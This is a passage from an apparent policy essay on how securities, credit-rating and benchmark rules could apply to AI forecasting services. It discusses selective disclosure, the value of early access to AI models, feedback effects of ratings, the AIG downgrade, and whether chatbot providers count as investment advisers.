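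A trading record is also a noisy measure of the company's forecasting skill. Suppose a system buys 100 unrelated contracts at 50 cents each and is right 55% of the time, which is a real advantage. It would still lose money about 13% of the time. Schwarz says that FutureSearch's profits fluctuate wildly because it has made so few trades. A customer would learn more from the accuracy of the same forecasts on questions chosen by somebody else, and the company would have nothing to gain from her reaction.

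## Who hears the forecast first

A forecaster who never trades can still sell a head start by sending her forecast to some clients before others, or by keeping her best work for those who pay most. Securities law is strict about this when the information comes from the company whose shares will move, and much looser when it comes from someone studying the company.

### What Regulation FD requires

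In the 1990s, US companies often disclosed their expected earnings to favoured analysts or fund managers before telling the public. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) compares this to insider trading, because the people who heard first profited from access rather than skill. The practice was often lawful, because the Supreme Court had held in *Dirks v. SEC* that an analyst who received a tip was liable only if the insider had breached a duty by giving it. Companies could also use information as a reward, and some shut analysts who criticised them out of calls and meetings.

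Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") took effect in October 2000. It applies when a listed company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, give material non-public information about the company to a broker, an investment adviser, a fund, or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is deliberate, the company must tell the public at the same time. If it is accidental, the company has 24 hours from when a senior official realises what happened, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. An accidental disclosure discovered on Friday evening can therefore wait until Monday morning.

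An executive probably breaks the rule if he privately tells an analyst that her earnings estimate is about right, just as he would if he told her it was too low. But under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, he may give her a minor detail, even if she combines it with others to reach an important conclusion.

The current text, in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret. It also exempts most communications about registered share offerings. The 2000 version's exemption for credit rating agencies has been removed. The rule does not list journalists, customers or suppliers among the recipients it covers. Investors cannot sue under it, and the SEC must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

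Regulation FD covers only what a company discloses about itself. Google's parent, Alphabet, could not privately tell a fund manager about a breakthrough that would move Alphabet's shares, unless the manager promised to keep it secret. But if Google's chatbot gives one customer a forecast that a bank is likely to fail, the rule doesn't apply, because the bank did not supply the information.

A listed company would probably be responsible if its own chatbot revealed unpublished sales figures while answering analysts' questions. But the 24 hours would start only when a senior official learned of the answer, and possibly nobody at the company would read it.

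### Whether the rule worked, and what it cost

If companies had been passing news to analysts, analysts' reports should have moved prices less once the practice stopped. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (2005) found that the price impact of analysts' forecasts and recommendations was 28% lower after the rule. The size of the drop varied with brokerage and stock characteristics related to how much selective disclosure there had been before.

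In 2005 a federal judge threw out the SEC's case against the software company Siebel Systems, the first Regulation FD case to reach court. The ruling allowed a test of the rule in reverse. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) compared the year before the decision with the year after. Analysts' reports moved share prices by an extra 0.09 percentage points a day after the decision, against 0.76% for the companies' own announcements. The increase was larger when the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management. Foreign companies with shares traded in the US, which the rule exempts, showed no significant increase.

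The effect lasted about four years and faded after the SEC brought another Regulation FD case in 2009. Nobody recorded what managers said in these meetings, so the evidence is indirect, but the timing and the comparison with foreign companies make leaks the most likely explanation. The rule's text stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from how likely managers thought the SEC was to punish them.

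The rule also had drawbacks for small companies. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, studied US companies from 1997 to 2002. An NBER summary of their work, *SEC Regulation FD Raises the Cost of Capital for Small Firms* (2005), reports that small companies lost 17% of the analysts who covered them, while large companies gained 7%. Large companies became almost twice as likely to announce earnings guidance voluntarily, but small ones barely changed. Investors then demanded higher returns from the small companies that had lost coverage, which made it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Technology shares crashed during the same period, so the rule may not explain all of these changes.

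In *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, Wang (2007) found that about half of the companies that had relied on private guidance stopped giving guidance rather than making it public, which left their investors less informed. In *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD*, Findlay and Mathew (2006) found that analysts at large brokerages lost their advantage in accuracy, but also that analysts' forecasts became less accurate overall.

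Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the research and concluded that investors in the average company were no worse informed, but that less information reached the market about small and high-technology companies. So equal access worked best for companies that many people already wanted to follow.

### How far an analyst may favour her clients

Regulation FD doesn't restrict what analysts do with their own conclusions. An analyst who works out from public records that a retailer is in trouble can sell that finding to ten hedge funds and never tell the public. Brokerages face an extra limit, as a case against Goldman Sachs illustrates.

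From 2006 to 2011, Goldman Sachs analysts met the bank's traders every week to share short-term trading ideas, in meetings called huddles. Under a programme called the Asymmetric Service Initiative, analysts then passed ideas to selected clients. FINRA's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures* describes a 2008 huddle in which an analyst said that companies with a certain kind of exposure, including one he named, would be under pressure. The next day he got approval to downgrade that company from "neutral" to "sell", and Goldman published the change the same day.

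Goldman paid a $22 million penalty, split between the SEC (2012) and FINRA. The regulators argued that Goldman lacked adequate controls against previews of rating changes, so they didn't have to prove that any client had traded on a preview. Goldman neither admitted nor denied the findings, except for facts it had already admitted to Massachusetts.

Under FINRA Rule 2241, a brokerage may sell different research to different customers, even if the two products reach opposite conclusions, as long as it warns customers that this can happen. But it may not give some customers the same recommendation earlier than others, or relabel a report as a separate product to do so. It doesn't have to give the research to customers who don't pay for it. A newsletter writer who isn't a brokerage has no such duty and can charge some readers to see a recommendation a day before others.

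### Two seconds before everyone else

The University of Michigan surveys US households about their finances and the economy, and its index of consumer sentiment can move the whole stock market. Thomson Reuters, a news and data company, agreed to pay the university more than $1 million for the exclusive right to distribute the index. Most Thomson Reuters subscribers received the figure at 9:55:00, five minutes before the public. According to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters suspends early release of key data* (2013), about a dozen clients paid extra to get it two seconds earlier.

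New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman investigated the early release and said two seconds was more than enough time for high-speed traders to take unfair advantage. Thomson Reuters suspended it in July 2013, and it ended permanently when the university moved the index to Bloomberg. Under the 2013 agreement, paying customers still got the index five minutes before the public. Schneiderman had objected to some paying customers getting it before others, much as FINRA does with brokerages.

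Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, studied trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index during those two seconds. On release days, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts in the first second, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. Bad news lowered the price by about 0.10% in that first second, and 89% of the move came in the first 200 milliseconds. The price had fully adjusted by 9:55:00, so an ordinary subscriber who bought then paid a fair price.

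After Thomson Reuters ended its two-second early release of the index, prices took several seconds longer to adjust. The difference remained when Hu and colleagues compared the index with similar economic figures that had never been released early. They conclude that the early release made the market more efficient, because the fast traders mostly competed with one another. Their conclusion assumes that everyone else knew about the two seconds and could avoid trading during them.

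Haeberle and Henderson (2016), in *Information-Dissemination Law*, go further and argue that releasing information to everyone at once can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Professionals with faster computers still trade on it first. An ordinary investor whose order arrives in the next few seconds gets a worse price, and she may have placed it because the rules led her to think that trading then was fair. Haeberle and Henderson accept that Regulation FD also protects people who trade in the days before an announcement, and they knew of no study that had compared the gains with the losses.

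Other evidence is less favourable to early release. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied individual shares instead of futures and found that those who traded aggressively in the two seconds made substantial profits, which suggests that they gained at other traders' expense. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* (Jackson, Jiang and Mitts) found that prices took minutes to adjust when the SEC accidentally sent company filings to a small group of investors before the public. A filing takes longer to interpret than a single number, so early readers keep their advantage for longer. A long AI analysis of a company's accounts is more like a filing, while an AI forecast of an interest-rate decision is more like the Michigan index.

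The reassuring result for Michigan also depends on a price that adjusts. Bank deposits have no such price, because depositors get a full dollar for each dollar they withdraw until the cash runs out. Suppose the bank from the earlier example can repay 40% of its deposits at once, and the forecasting service sends its 95% warning to its largest clients an hour early. If those clients hold 40% of the deposits, they can take all the cash, and everyone else has to wait for the deposit insurer or the liquidator. Releasing the forecast to everyone at once would share the losses more fairly, but it would not save the bank.

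### Why anyone pays for information

Suppose it costs $1 million to find out whether a company's new drug works. If a rule forced the investor who paid for the research to announce the result before trading, the share price would adjust at once and she would lose her $1 million. Next time, nobody would pay for the research. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information when information is costly, because if they did, nobody would profit from finding it. In their model, random trading partly hides what informed traders know, which lets them profit from it. More people buy information until the extra profit just covers its cost.

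This is a good argument against making every forecaster publish for free, but a weaker one for letting forecasters give some paying clients a head start, since they can charge every client and send the forecast to all of them at the same moment. Many customers also don't need to be first. Someone who asks FutureSearch how widespread colds will be in 2040 loses nothing if a stranger gets the same answer a day earlier.

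### What early access to a model is worth

Someone with early access to a better AI model has a head start on every question she asks it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, give some idea of the value. They had GPT-4 label news headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They simulated buying the shares with good news and shorting those with bad news, holding them for a day. All the headlines dated from after September 2021, when the model's training data ended.

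The strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The table gives its annual Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary. The US stock market's long-run ratio is roughly 0.4.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Public access to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | None |
| 2022 | 3.68 | None |
| 2023 | 2.33 | From March |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | Throughout |

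Lopez-Lira and Tang see the decline as suggestive evidence that the advantage shrinks as more investors use such models. Adoption can't explain the first part of the decline, because the Sharpe ratio had already dropped by almost half in 2022, and ChatGPT launched only at the end of November that year. The later decline fits their explanation better, but it could be partly luck, because a Sharpe ratio measured over a single quarter is typically off by about 2 through chance alone.

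The first two rows are a better measure of early access because they show what trading on GPT-4 could have earned before the public had it. The better model also had a higher Sharpe ratio over the whole period, 2.97 for GPT-4 against 1.66 for the older GPT-3.5. At 10% annual volatility, a fund would have made about 30% a year with GPT-4 and 17% with GPT-3.5, before trading costs. Those costs would have taken much of the profit for most people, and Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited the pattern. Early access is therefore worth most to professional trading firms.

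### Three kinds of better access

AI companies already offer unequal access. Customers who pay more can use stronger models, run more agents on a question or, with some services, get faster answers. Developers also have each new model before anyone else because they have to test it.

Suppose a brokerage sold such a service and regulators treated its answers as research. Under FINRA's rule, charging more for a stronger model would probably be acceptable because the answers differ, and the brokerage would only have to warn the other customers. Selling the same model at two speeds would be harder to defend. If thousands of customers use the service after breaking news, those who get an answer in 30 seconds can trade before those who wait five minutes, as in the Michigan arrangement but with a longer head start.

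A developer that lets a favoured hedge fund use an unreleased model resembles Goldman more closely. The fund can get the model's answers about any company before the model is released and millions of users get similar ones. If those users trade on the answers, the fund has in effect had a preview of a rating change. If the developer uses the unreleased model to trade for itself, that is a form of trading ahead.

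### A private answer has no publication date

An equal-release rule needs a moment when the information becomes public and a list of people entitled to it. An analyst's report has both, but a chatbot produces a forecast only when someone asks for it. If one customer asks about a bank at 9:00 and another at 9:05, the first gets a forecast five minutes earlier, even though nobody chose to favor her.

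Publishing each answer immediately would give everyone equal access, but it would also reveal the question. A fund manager whose question contained her own research would lose the benefit of that research, so she would stop using the service. Grossman and Stiglitz described this problem. A rule modelled on Regulation FD would also not cover most individual answers, since few are material on their own.

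As with the ban on trading before an update, the release of a new model works better as the moment of publication, because it has a date and the developer decides who gets the model early. A rule could require the developer to give the model to every customer at a given price level at the same time, without publishing anyone's questions. A safety tester could still get the model first after agreeing not to trade on it, much as Regulation FD allows disclosure to someone who promises confidentiality.

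### A public feed, a delay or a warning

A more ambitious remedy is a public feed of the forecasts users request most often. The provider might publish its current probabilities on interest rates, elections and large companies every hour. This would remove the advantage of asking first and give researchers the dated record they need to check accuracy.

Choosing the questions by popularity would be dangerous, though. If a bank appeared on the list, depositors would learn that many people were worried about it, and might run even if the forecast probability of failure was low. A fixed list, such as all banks above a certain size, avoids that signal, but the published probability could still start a run. The provider could publish when markets are closed, as European rules generally require for credit ratings of governments, so that ordinary investors would not compete with high-speed traders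 in the first second after publication.

A feed also makes everyone rely on the same number at the same time, which makes investors' shared errors hard to cancel out. I would limit the feed to subjects where many people already act on the provider's answers.

The second remedy is to delay internal use of a new model. The ban on trading before an update would also cover the developer's business partners, and would last until customers had the new model. Haeberle and Henderson note that the University of Michigan could lawfully have traded on its own index weeks before releasing it, so this rule would be stricter than the law for other producers of information. The argument for a stricter rule is that customers who rely on a developer's current model may be trading against the developer or its partners, who are using the next one.

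The delay would give a developer that trades a reason to release a model before finishing safety testing. Measuring the delay from a fixed date after training, instead of from release, would remove that incentive, but the developer could then trade on a model its customers didn't have yet. A developer that doesn't trade has no such conflict, so the simplest version of the rule is to bar companies that sell general access to their models from trading. A hedge fund that builds a system only for itself could keep trading, because it has no customers to disadvantage.

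Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy. A provider would state which stronger or faster versions exist, what kinds of customers have them, and whether any trading firm is using an unreleased model. FINRA already requires a similar warning from brokerages that sell several research products. The Michigan data suggest that disclosure helps because investors who knew about the two-second window could avoid trading in it. Investors can't avoid a competitor's better model this way if its lead lasts for months. Still, an investor who knows that professionals have a stronger version of her chatbot has good reason not to trade on the chatbot's reading of the morning's news.

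Both the delay and the disclosure would depend on enforcement, as the Siebel case showed for Regulation FD. AI companies would be easier for inspectors to check than private meetings are for the SEC, because a developer can log which account used which model, and when. Ali and colleagues had to infer what managers told analysts from later price movements.

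## Credit ratings and benchmarks: forecasts that contracts depend on

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will default, and many contracts specify what happens when the rating changes. A downgrade can raise the interest a company pays, let its lenders demand early repayment, or force a fund to sell the company's bonds, and each of these makes default more likely. Rating agencies are therefore the closest legal parallel to the service that published a 95% chance of a bank failing. Some of the rules for these agencies address their influence as well as their motives.

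### How a downgrade can make itself accurate

Suppose a company's profit next year is equally likely to be anything between $40 million and $140 million, and the company defaults if the profit doesn't cover its interest. Its loan contract sets the interest at $50 million with a high rating and $90 million with a low one, so the chance of default is 10% with the high rating and 50% with the low one. If the agency reserves high ratings for companies with less than a 20% chance of default, whichever rating it issues will be accurate.

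*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) builds a fuller version of this model, in which the owners decide when to stop paying. A lower rating raises the company's interest payments, so the owners default sooner when cash flow weakens. An agency that wants to be accurate must then lower the rating further, which raises the interest again. More than one stable outcome is possible. Ratings are higher, interest is lower and default is less likely in the "soft" outcome than in the "tough" one. The ratings are accurate in both, and the tough outcome is worse only because more companies go bankrupt. In the paper's main numerical example, bankruptcy costs take about 10% of the company's value in the tough outcome and almost nothing in the soft one.

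The model has only one accurate rating policy if a company's interest payments don't depend on its rating, or under the standard assumption that its cash flow grows or shrinks at random around a steady trend. When there are several accurate policies, a small shock such as a rise in interest rates can eliminate the lenient one, and a highly rated company may then drop several grades at once or default immediately.

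The agencies took some time to work out what to do about this. When the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, it had several rating triggers, which are contract clauses that take effect on a downgrade. Days later, Standard & Poor's (S&P) explained that it typically ignored such triggers, because it made little sense to lower a rating on the ground that S&P might lower it. S&P revised this view in 2004. Moody's found in 2002 that 87.5% of the companies it surveyed had triggers, and began testing whether companies could survive if theirs took effect. Manso objects that a company can fail this test and still deserve its high rating, since the test only shows that the company would fail if it were downgraded. Downgrading it because of the test would cause that failure.

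Manso concludes that agencies should care about the borrower's survival as well as accuracy, and suggests that the borrower pay the agency a small fee for as long as it stays out of default. This is close to the usual arrangement, which critics regard as a conflict of interest. If the fee is tiny, it affects the agency's choice only between ratings that would both be accurate. But it is difficult to keep the fee that small. Manso cites research showing that agencies gave unduly favourable ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities, a market with few customers.

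### AIG in September 2008

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, had sold protection against losses on mortgage-linked securities. Its contracts let customers demand more collateral, meaning cash or securities held as a guarantee, if AIG's own rating fell. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) quotes AIG's published estimate that, as of 31 July, a downgrade to A1 by Moody's and A+ by S&P would let customers demand about $13.3 billion in collateral. A downgrade one grade further would let them demand another $1.2 billion.

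S&P cut AIG's rating on 15 September, partly because the company had become less able to meet further collateral calls. According to ProPublica, the downgrade forced AIG to find another $14.5 billion in collateral (the sum of two published figures). The next day the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion to save the company.

AIG's parent company had started July with $17.6 billion in cash, according to AIG's *Form 10-K*, but the downgrade was only one of the demands on that cash.

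| Demand on AIG's cash in 2008 | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra collateral as the insured securities lost value | July–August | $5.9 billion |
| Support for its securities-lending business | By the end of August | $3.3 billion |
| Cash returned to borrowers of its securities | 15 September | $5.2 billion |
| Extra collateral because of the downgrade | From 15 September | $14.5 billion |

The third row describes an ordinary run. AIG had lent out bonds in return for cash and invested much of the cash in mortgage securities that it couldn't sell quickly. When the borrowers lost confidence, they took their cash back, which required no rating clause. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, put AIG's losses from its two mortgage-related businesses at around $50 billion by the day of the rescue, and conclude that it was short of both cash and sound assets. So S&P's downgrade reflected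 a real problem and also made it more urgent. It is unclear how long AIG would have lasted without the downgrade.

Still, the clauses made the danger easier to measure than the risk that nervous uninsured depositors will withdraw their money. A supervisor could have added up the sums they covered before any agency acted, which is not possible when readers are free to respond as they like.

### Rules that respond to influence

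The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) explains why credit ratings need stricter treatment than analysts' reports. Ratings "are not mere opinions about a value or a price", because they have regulatory value for banks, insurers and other institutional investors.

The most distinctive rules concern credit ratings of governments. Each December, an agency publishes a calendar of the dates on which it may issue these ratings in the following year. Every date must be a Friday, and the agency must publish the rating after EU markets have closed. If the government didn't ask for the rating, the agency may set at most three dates a year. It may not announce a revision for a group of countries without a report on each country, and it may not recommend policies to a government.

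Investors therefore have a weekend to read the report before they can trade on it. They also can't infer anything from the timing, because the agency chose the date months earlier. But an agency that spots a problem in March may have no scheduled date until May. EU law lets an agency depart from the calendar when it must do so to keep its ratings timely. *Deviations from the sovereign ratings calendar* (2023), by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that the agency doesn't need ESMA's permission but must publish its reasons and may not deviate routinely.

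S&P made an unscheduled cut to France's rating, from AA- to A+, on Friday 17 October 2025. The yield on ten-year French bonds rose by only 0.03 percentage points, to 3.39% (Oninvest, *French bond yields rose after an unscheduled downgrade by S&P*). One small rise is weak evidence against the calendar for rating announcements, since investors may have expected the downgrade. Four days later, S&P Global Ratings (2025) also announced downgrades for bodies including the Paris public hospitals, because it sets their ratings equal to the state's.

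Other EU rules apply to ratings of companies too. An agency must notify the borrower a full working day before publication, so the borrower can check the data. The earlier rule required 12 hours' notice, which could fall overnight. Only a short list of people may receive the notice, because anyone who sees it could trade on it. Agencies must also invite comments before changing their methods. ESMA checks that the methods are rigorous and tested against past results, but it may not decide whether a method is appropriate or a rating is right.

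Borrowers and investors can claim damages if an agency breaks these rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affects the rating. A borrower ruined by an accurate downgrade therefore has no remedy.

### Whether mechanical reliance fell

After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to weaken the link between ratings and forced action. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) required US federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. It did not cover state rules or private contracts. The EU planned to delete references to ratings from its law by 2020 if it could find alternatives. It also told financial institutions to assess credit risk themselves and not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates financial regulators, reviewed national efforts and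 found significant progress but wanted more work.

Private reliance on credit ratings rose anyway. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022) searched the investment rules that bond funds file with regulators. The share of funds whose rules mentioned ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020 in the United States, and from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021 in Europe.

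These figures don't measure whether section 939A achieved its purpose of removing reliance on ratings from federal rules. They also count any mention of ratings, including loose ones, and some funds may hold a tenth of their assets outside the stated range. But fund rules do constrain what funds hold. Funds that promised "investment grade" bonds, the safer grades, had 96% of their corporate bond holdings in those grades, compared with 60% for funds whose rules didn't mention ratings. Investors have sued over departures from fund rules, and the brokerage Schwab paid $119 million to settle one such case.

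Baghai and colleagues suggest that ratings may have no practical substitute, that fund managers compete by offering investors firm limits, and that people keep using the rating scale because everyone knows it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016) found no full substitute. Market prices swing too much, and traders could manipulate them to trigger a rule. Banks' internal models cost a lot and are hard to compare. The Commission considered banning rating clauses in contracts but noted that a ban would restrict freedom of contract and need a compelling public interest to justify it.

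### Benchmarks and the value that depends on them

A benchmark is a published number, such as an interest rate or a share index, used in contracts to calculate payments or measure performance. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was the best known. Each day a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks, and the average helped to set payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Some traders persuaded colleagues to skew their estimates to benefit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures to look healthier. Barclays paid about $450 million in June 2012 to settle with US and British authorities, and other banks later settled too.

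Manipulation of LIBOR could cost people money even if they didn't believe the rate, because their contracts used it. The EU responded with the Benchmarks Regulation of 2016, which accordingly ties its strictest duties to how much money depends on a benchmark. A benchmark is "critical" if contracts and funds worth at least €500 billion use it, and supervisors can then order its administrator to keep publishing it. A benchmark is "significant" if the contracts and funds using it are worth at least €50 billion on average over six months.

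Until the end of 2025, administrators of small benchmarks also had to follow detailed rules on governance, data and conflicts of interest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) removed most of these rules from 1 January 2026 because lawmakers thought the burden was disproportionate. The main duties now apply to critical and significant benchmarks and to certain climate benchmarks. Administrators must monitor the combined use of all versions of a benchmark and notify the regulator when it reaches €50 billion. They then have 60 working days to seek authorisation or its equivalent. If they fail to comply, the regulator can bar new uses and make existing users find a replacement.

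After hearing from the administrator, a regulator can also designate a smaller benchmark if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. Copenhagen's interbank rate remains under supervision because its use exceeds the €50 billion threshold, according to FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark*.

### AI scores that already trigger decisions

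Credit scores are statistical forecasts of whether a person will fall behind on payments, and lenders have long used them to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Upstart, a US company, supplies banks with a machine-learning version, and it reports that more than 90% of the loans involve no human decision. Manso's problem appears here on a small scale, because a borrower with a worse score pays more interest, which makes repayment harder. But a lender with thousands of similar borrowers can measure this effect by varying the interest rate at random, which isn't possible with a single company like AIG.

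Some US home insurers use a model from ZestyAI to judge a property's wildfire risk. In proxy voting, where fund managers vote on behalf of shareholders, JPMorgan's asset management arm moved in January 2026 to replace outside advisers in the US with an in-house AI tool. Contracts depend on a model most directly in certain catastrophe bonds, an older case that involves no language model. These bonds pay insurers after a disaster if a computer model's estimate of the losses passes a set level, and their contracts fix the version of the model in advance.

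Public examples of a loan or bond that names a general AI forecasting system are hard to find, but the incentive to write one is growing because AI can supply a cheap opinion on any borrower at any time, which rating reformers lacked. A US agency could replace the ratings in a rule with an AI system's probability of default and still comply with section 939A. Before language models existed, the FSB's reviewers warned against replacing reliance on agencies with mechanical reliance on a few other measures, as Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on 'uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance* reports. Leading AI models also tend to be wrong in the same cases, so using several would help less than it appears.

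### A fixed figure and a chance to correct it

A release calendar works only if the figure stays the same between dates. A rating may last for months, but an AI system can give a different probability each time someone asks. Suppose a lender may raise a company's interest rate if an AI system puts its chance of default above 30%, and the system's answers exceed 30% one time in 20 by chance. A lender who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one such answer. The contract should therefore name a single figure that the provider publishes on a set date. A calendar is of little use for private answers, which have no publication date.

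A Friday evening release about a bank would give the authorities two days to arrange a sale or a guarantee, but many depositors can move their money by phone before Monday. The EU rule works better for bonds because bond markets close for the weekend.

Giving the subject a chance to correct facts would also work well for published AI forecasts. The provider would send a bank its list of facts and sources a working day before publishing a forecast about it, and the bank could point out, for example, that an article described a different company with a similar name. Because models from different companies often make the same mistake after reading the same bad article, one correction could prevent several wrong forecasts. The bank could dispute the facts but not negotiate the probability. The few people who saw the notice would have to be barred from trading, as they would be for a rating. Giving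 advance notice of each private answer is unworkable, so for those the provider would need a standing channel for corrections.

The published methods for an AI forecast would include the number of runs, the adjustment to the final probability and the date of the next model update. Full disclosure would create a risk that it doesn't create for ratings, because a company that knew which websites the system searched could plant flattering articles there. A supervisor could see the list of sources without publishing it.

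Contracts can also outlast the models they name, because AI companies retire old versions. Benchmark law provides for this problem. When the EU narrowed its rules in 2026, it kept applying the provisions on replacing a discontinued benchmark to benchmarks of every size. A contract that depends on an AI model would need a fallback from the start.

### Duties that grow with use

The benchmark threshold would suit AI forecasts that contracts name. A start-up would have no duties under the law while few contracts used its default probabilities, and would take on more as the value of those contracts rose. The rule on adding versions together would be important because many apps run on a few underlying models. A provider may not know how its customers use its answers, but regulated firms could report their use. The European Commission (2026) got figures on the use of several Asian currency benchmarks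 by asking market participants.

Contract value would miss the bank run, however, because the depositors acted on a forecast that appeared in no contract. Supervisors could instead count users, as the EU already does for very large online platforms and search engines, which face extra duties above 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a user count doesn't distinguish people who move their savings from people who want a recipe. Supervisors could use contract value for banks and funds, and also survey savers to estimate how many act on a provider's financial answers.

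Neither count determines which accurate forecast to publish. Manso's argument implies that a provider also has a duty to publish 20% when it knows that 20% and 95% would both be accurate. No regulator imposes this duty on rating agencies. It wouldn't suppress a warning about a bank that is already insolvent, because 20% would then be false. A breach would be hard to prove, since a provider can seldom know how depositors would have reacted to a number it didn't publish. Where there are many similar cases, providers could learn some of this by withholding some forecasts as a test.

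### Banning mechanical reliance

Section 939A came after rules and contracts had used ratings for decades, and the fund data show how hard that reliance is to reverse. Few public rules refer to AI forecasts yet, so banning their use as regulatory triggers now would cause little disruption.

A ban on private clauses would face the Commission's objection about freedom of contract. The EU's milder wording, which lets a firm use a rating but not rely on it solely or mechanistically, could apply to banks, insurers and funds that use AI. But an employee who approves every AI recommendation in ten seconds satisfies that wording without adding any judgment. Inspectors could check how often employees overrule the system, and whether their decisions turn out better than its recommendations when they do.

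Better clauses would remove some of the danger without a ban. A contract could raise the interest rate gradually instead of all at once at a single threshold, or give the borrower a month to find cash before collateral falls due. When forecasts disagree, the choice of which one counts also matters. In Manso's model, if contracts follow the lower of two agencies' ratings, both agencies end up giving tough ratings, because either can turn tougher, push the borrower closer to default, and so make its own rating accurate and its rival's wrong. If contracts follow the higher rating, both end up giving soft ones. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

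A clause that takes effect only when two AI forecasts both pass the threshold would similarly protect a borrower from one bad forecast. Lenders would want a higher interest rate, because they would sometimes have to wait while a borrower's finances got worse.

### Whether designation protects the largest providers

In 1975 the SEC began to accept ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its capital rules for brokers, and for decades it decided case by case which agencies qualified. By the start of the 2000s only Moody's, S&P and Fitch qualified. Critics say the system protected them from competition, because a new agency had to be widely recognized to get the status, which it needed in order to become widely recognized.

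Some evidence suggests that regulatory certification itself gives ratings influence. Manso describes a study by Kisgen and Strahan of what happened when US regulators certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Borrowing costs fell for companies that Dominion rated more highly than the other agencies did, even though investors could already read Dominion's ratings before it was certified.

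Rules designed to help smaller agencies haven't done much either. The EU's 2013 reform encouraged borrowers to consider agencies with no more than 10% of the market. The Commission nevertheless found that the market had become slightly more concentrated, and three agencies earned about 92% of EU revenue in 2014. Designation can't be the only cause of this concentration. Borrowers prefer agencies that investors know, and investors prefer agencies that cover many borrowers, so a few would probably dominate even without designation. The chatbot market became similarly concentrated without any designation.

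The American status was a privilege because official rules counted only the ratings of agencies that had it. A benchmark threshold mainly imposes duties on large administrators and spares small ones, which should help newcomers. Even so, the EU lets an administrator ask for designation once use of its benchmarks reaches €20 billion, which suggests some administrators value the status. A bank's compliance staff might likewise prefer a designated AI provider because nobody would blame them for choosing it.

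Regulators can limit this by never requiring anyone to use a designated provider's forecast and by letting any system with a good public record compete on the same questions. They should also set the threshold well above the size of the specialist start-ups, whose best systems already match superforecasters.

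## Who the rules cover, and forecasts outside finance

A size threshold for duties matters only if the law covers the provider. Most of the American rules described so far apply only to brokerages, listed companies or registered rating agencies. A company that offers a general chatbot is usually none of these, so its position under US law depends mainly on whether it is an investment adviser.

### Advisers and publishers

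The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them, either in person or through publications. On its own, this definition would cover every financial newspaper, so a clause called the publisher's exclusion leaves out the publisher of any genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication of "general and regular circulation".

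An adviser normally has to register with the SEC or a state, act in its clients' best interest, disclose its conflicts and keep records for inspectors. A publisher has none of these duties, although Rule 10b-5 still prohibits it from defrauding its readers.

The Supreme Court interpreted the exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that recommended shares, the main one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe, but for two different reasons.

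Five justices held that he was a publisher. They reasoned that Congress had worried about advisers who win a client's trust and manage her affairs, whereas Lowe sent everyone the same text. His newsletters qualified as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". The five also said that a genuine publication offers disinterested commentary, unlike a tout who promotes shares for his own gain. The words "general and regular" excluded tipsters who send a bulletin whenever it suits them. Lowe had advertised two issues a month and managed eight in 15 months, but the majority accepted this because he hadn't timed them to market events. The other three justices thought he was an adviser but that the First Amendment protected him anyway.

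A publisher who has personal contact with subscribers can lose the exclusion. In 2000 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Yun Soo Oh Park, who sold share tips online as "Tokyo Joe". The SEC alleged that he had advised subscribers individually by e-mail and in a chat room, and had recommended shares he was about to sell.

### A chatbot against each part of the definition

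A chatbot's provider probably meets the basic definition of an adviser. Subscription fees are compensation, and since 1987 SEC staff have read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, which would probably cover advertising on a free version. The staff also treat anyone who gives specific investment advice on more than rare and isolated occasions as being in the business of advising.

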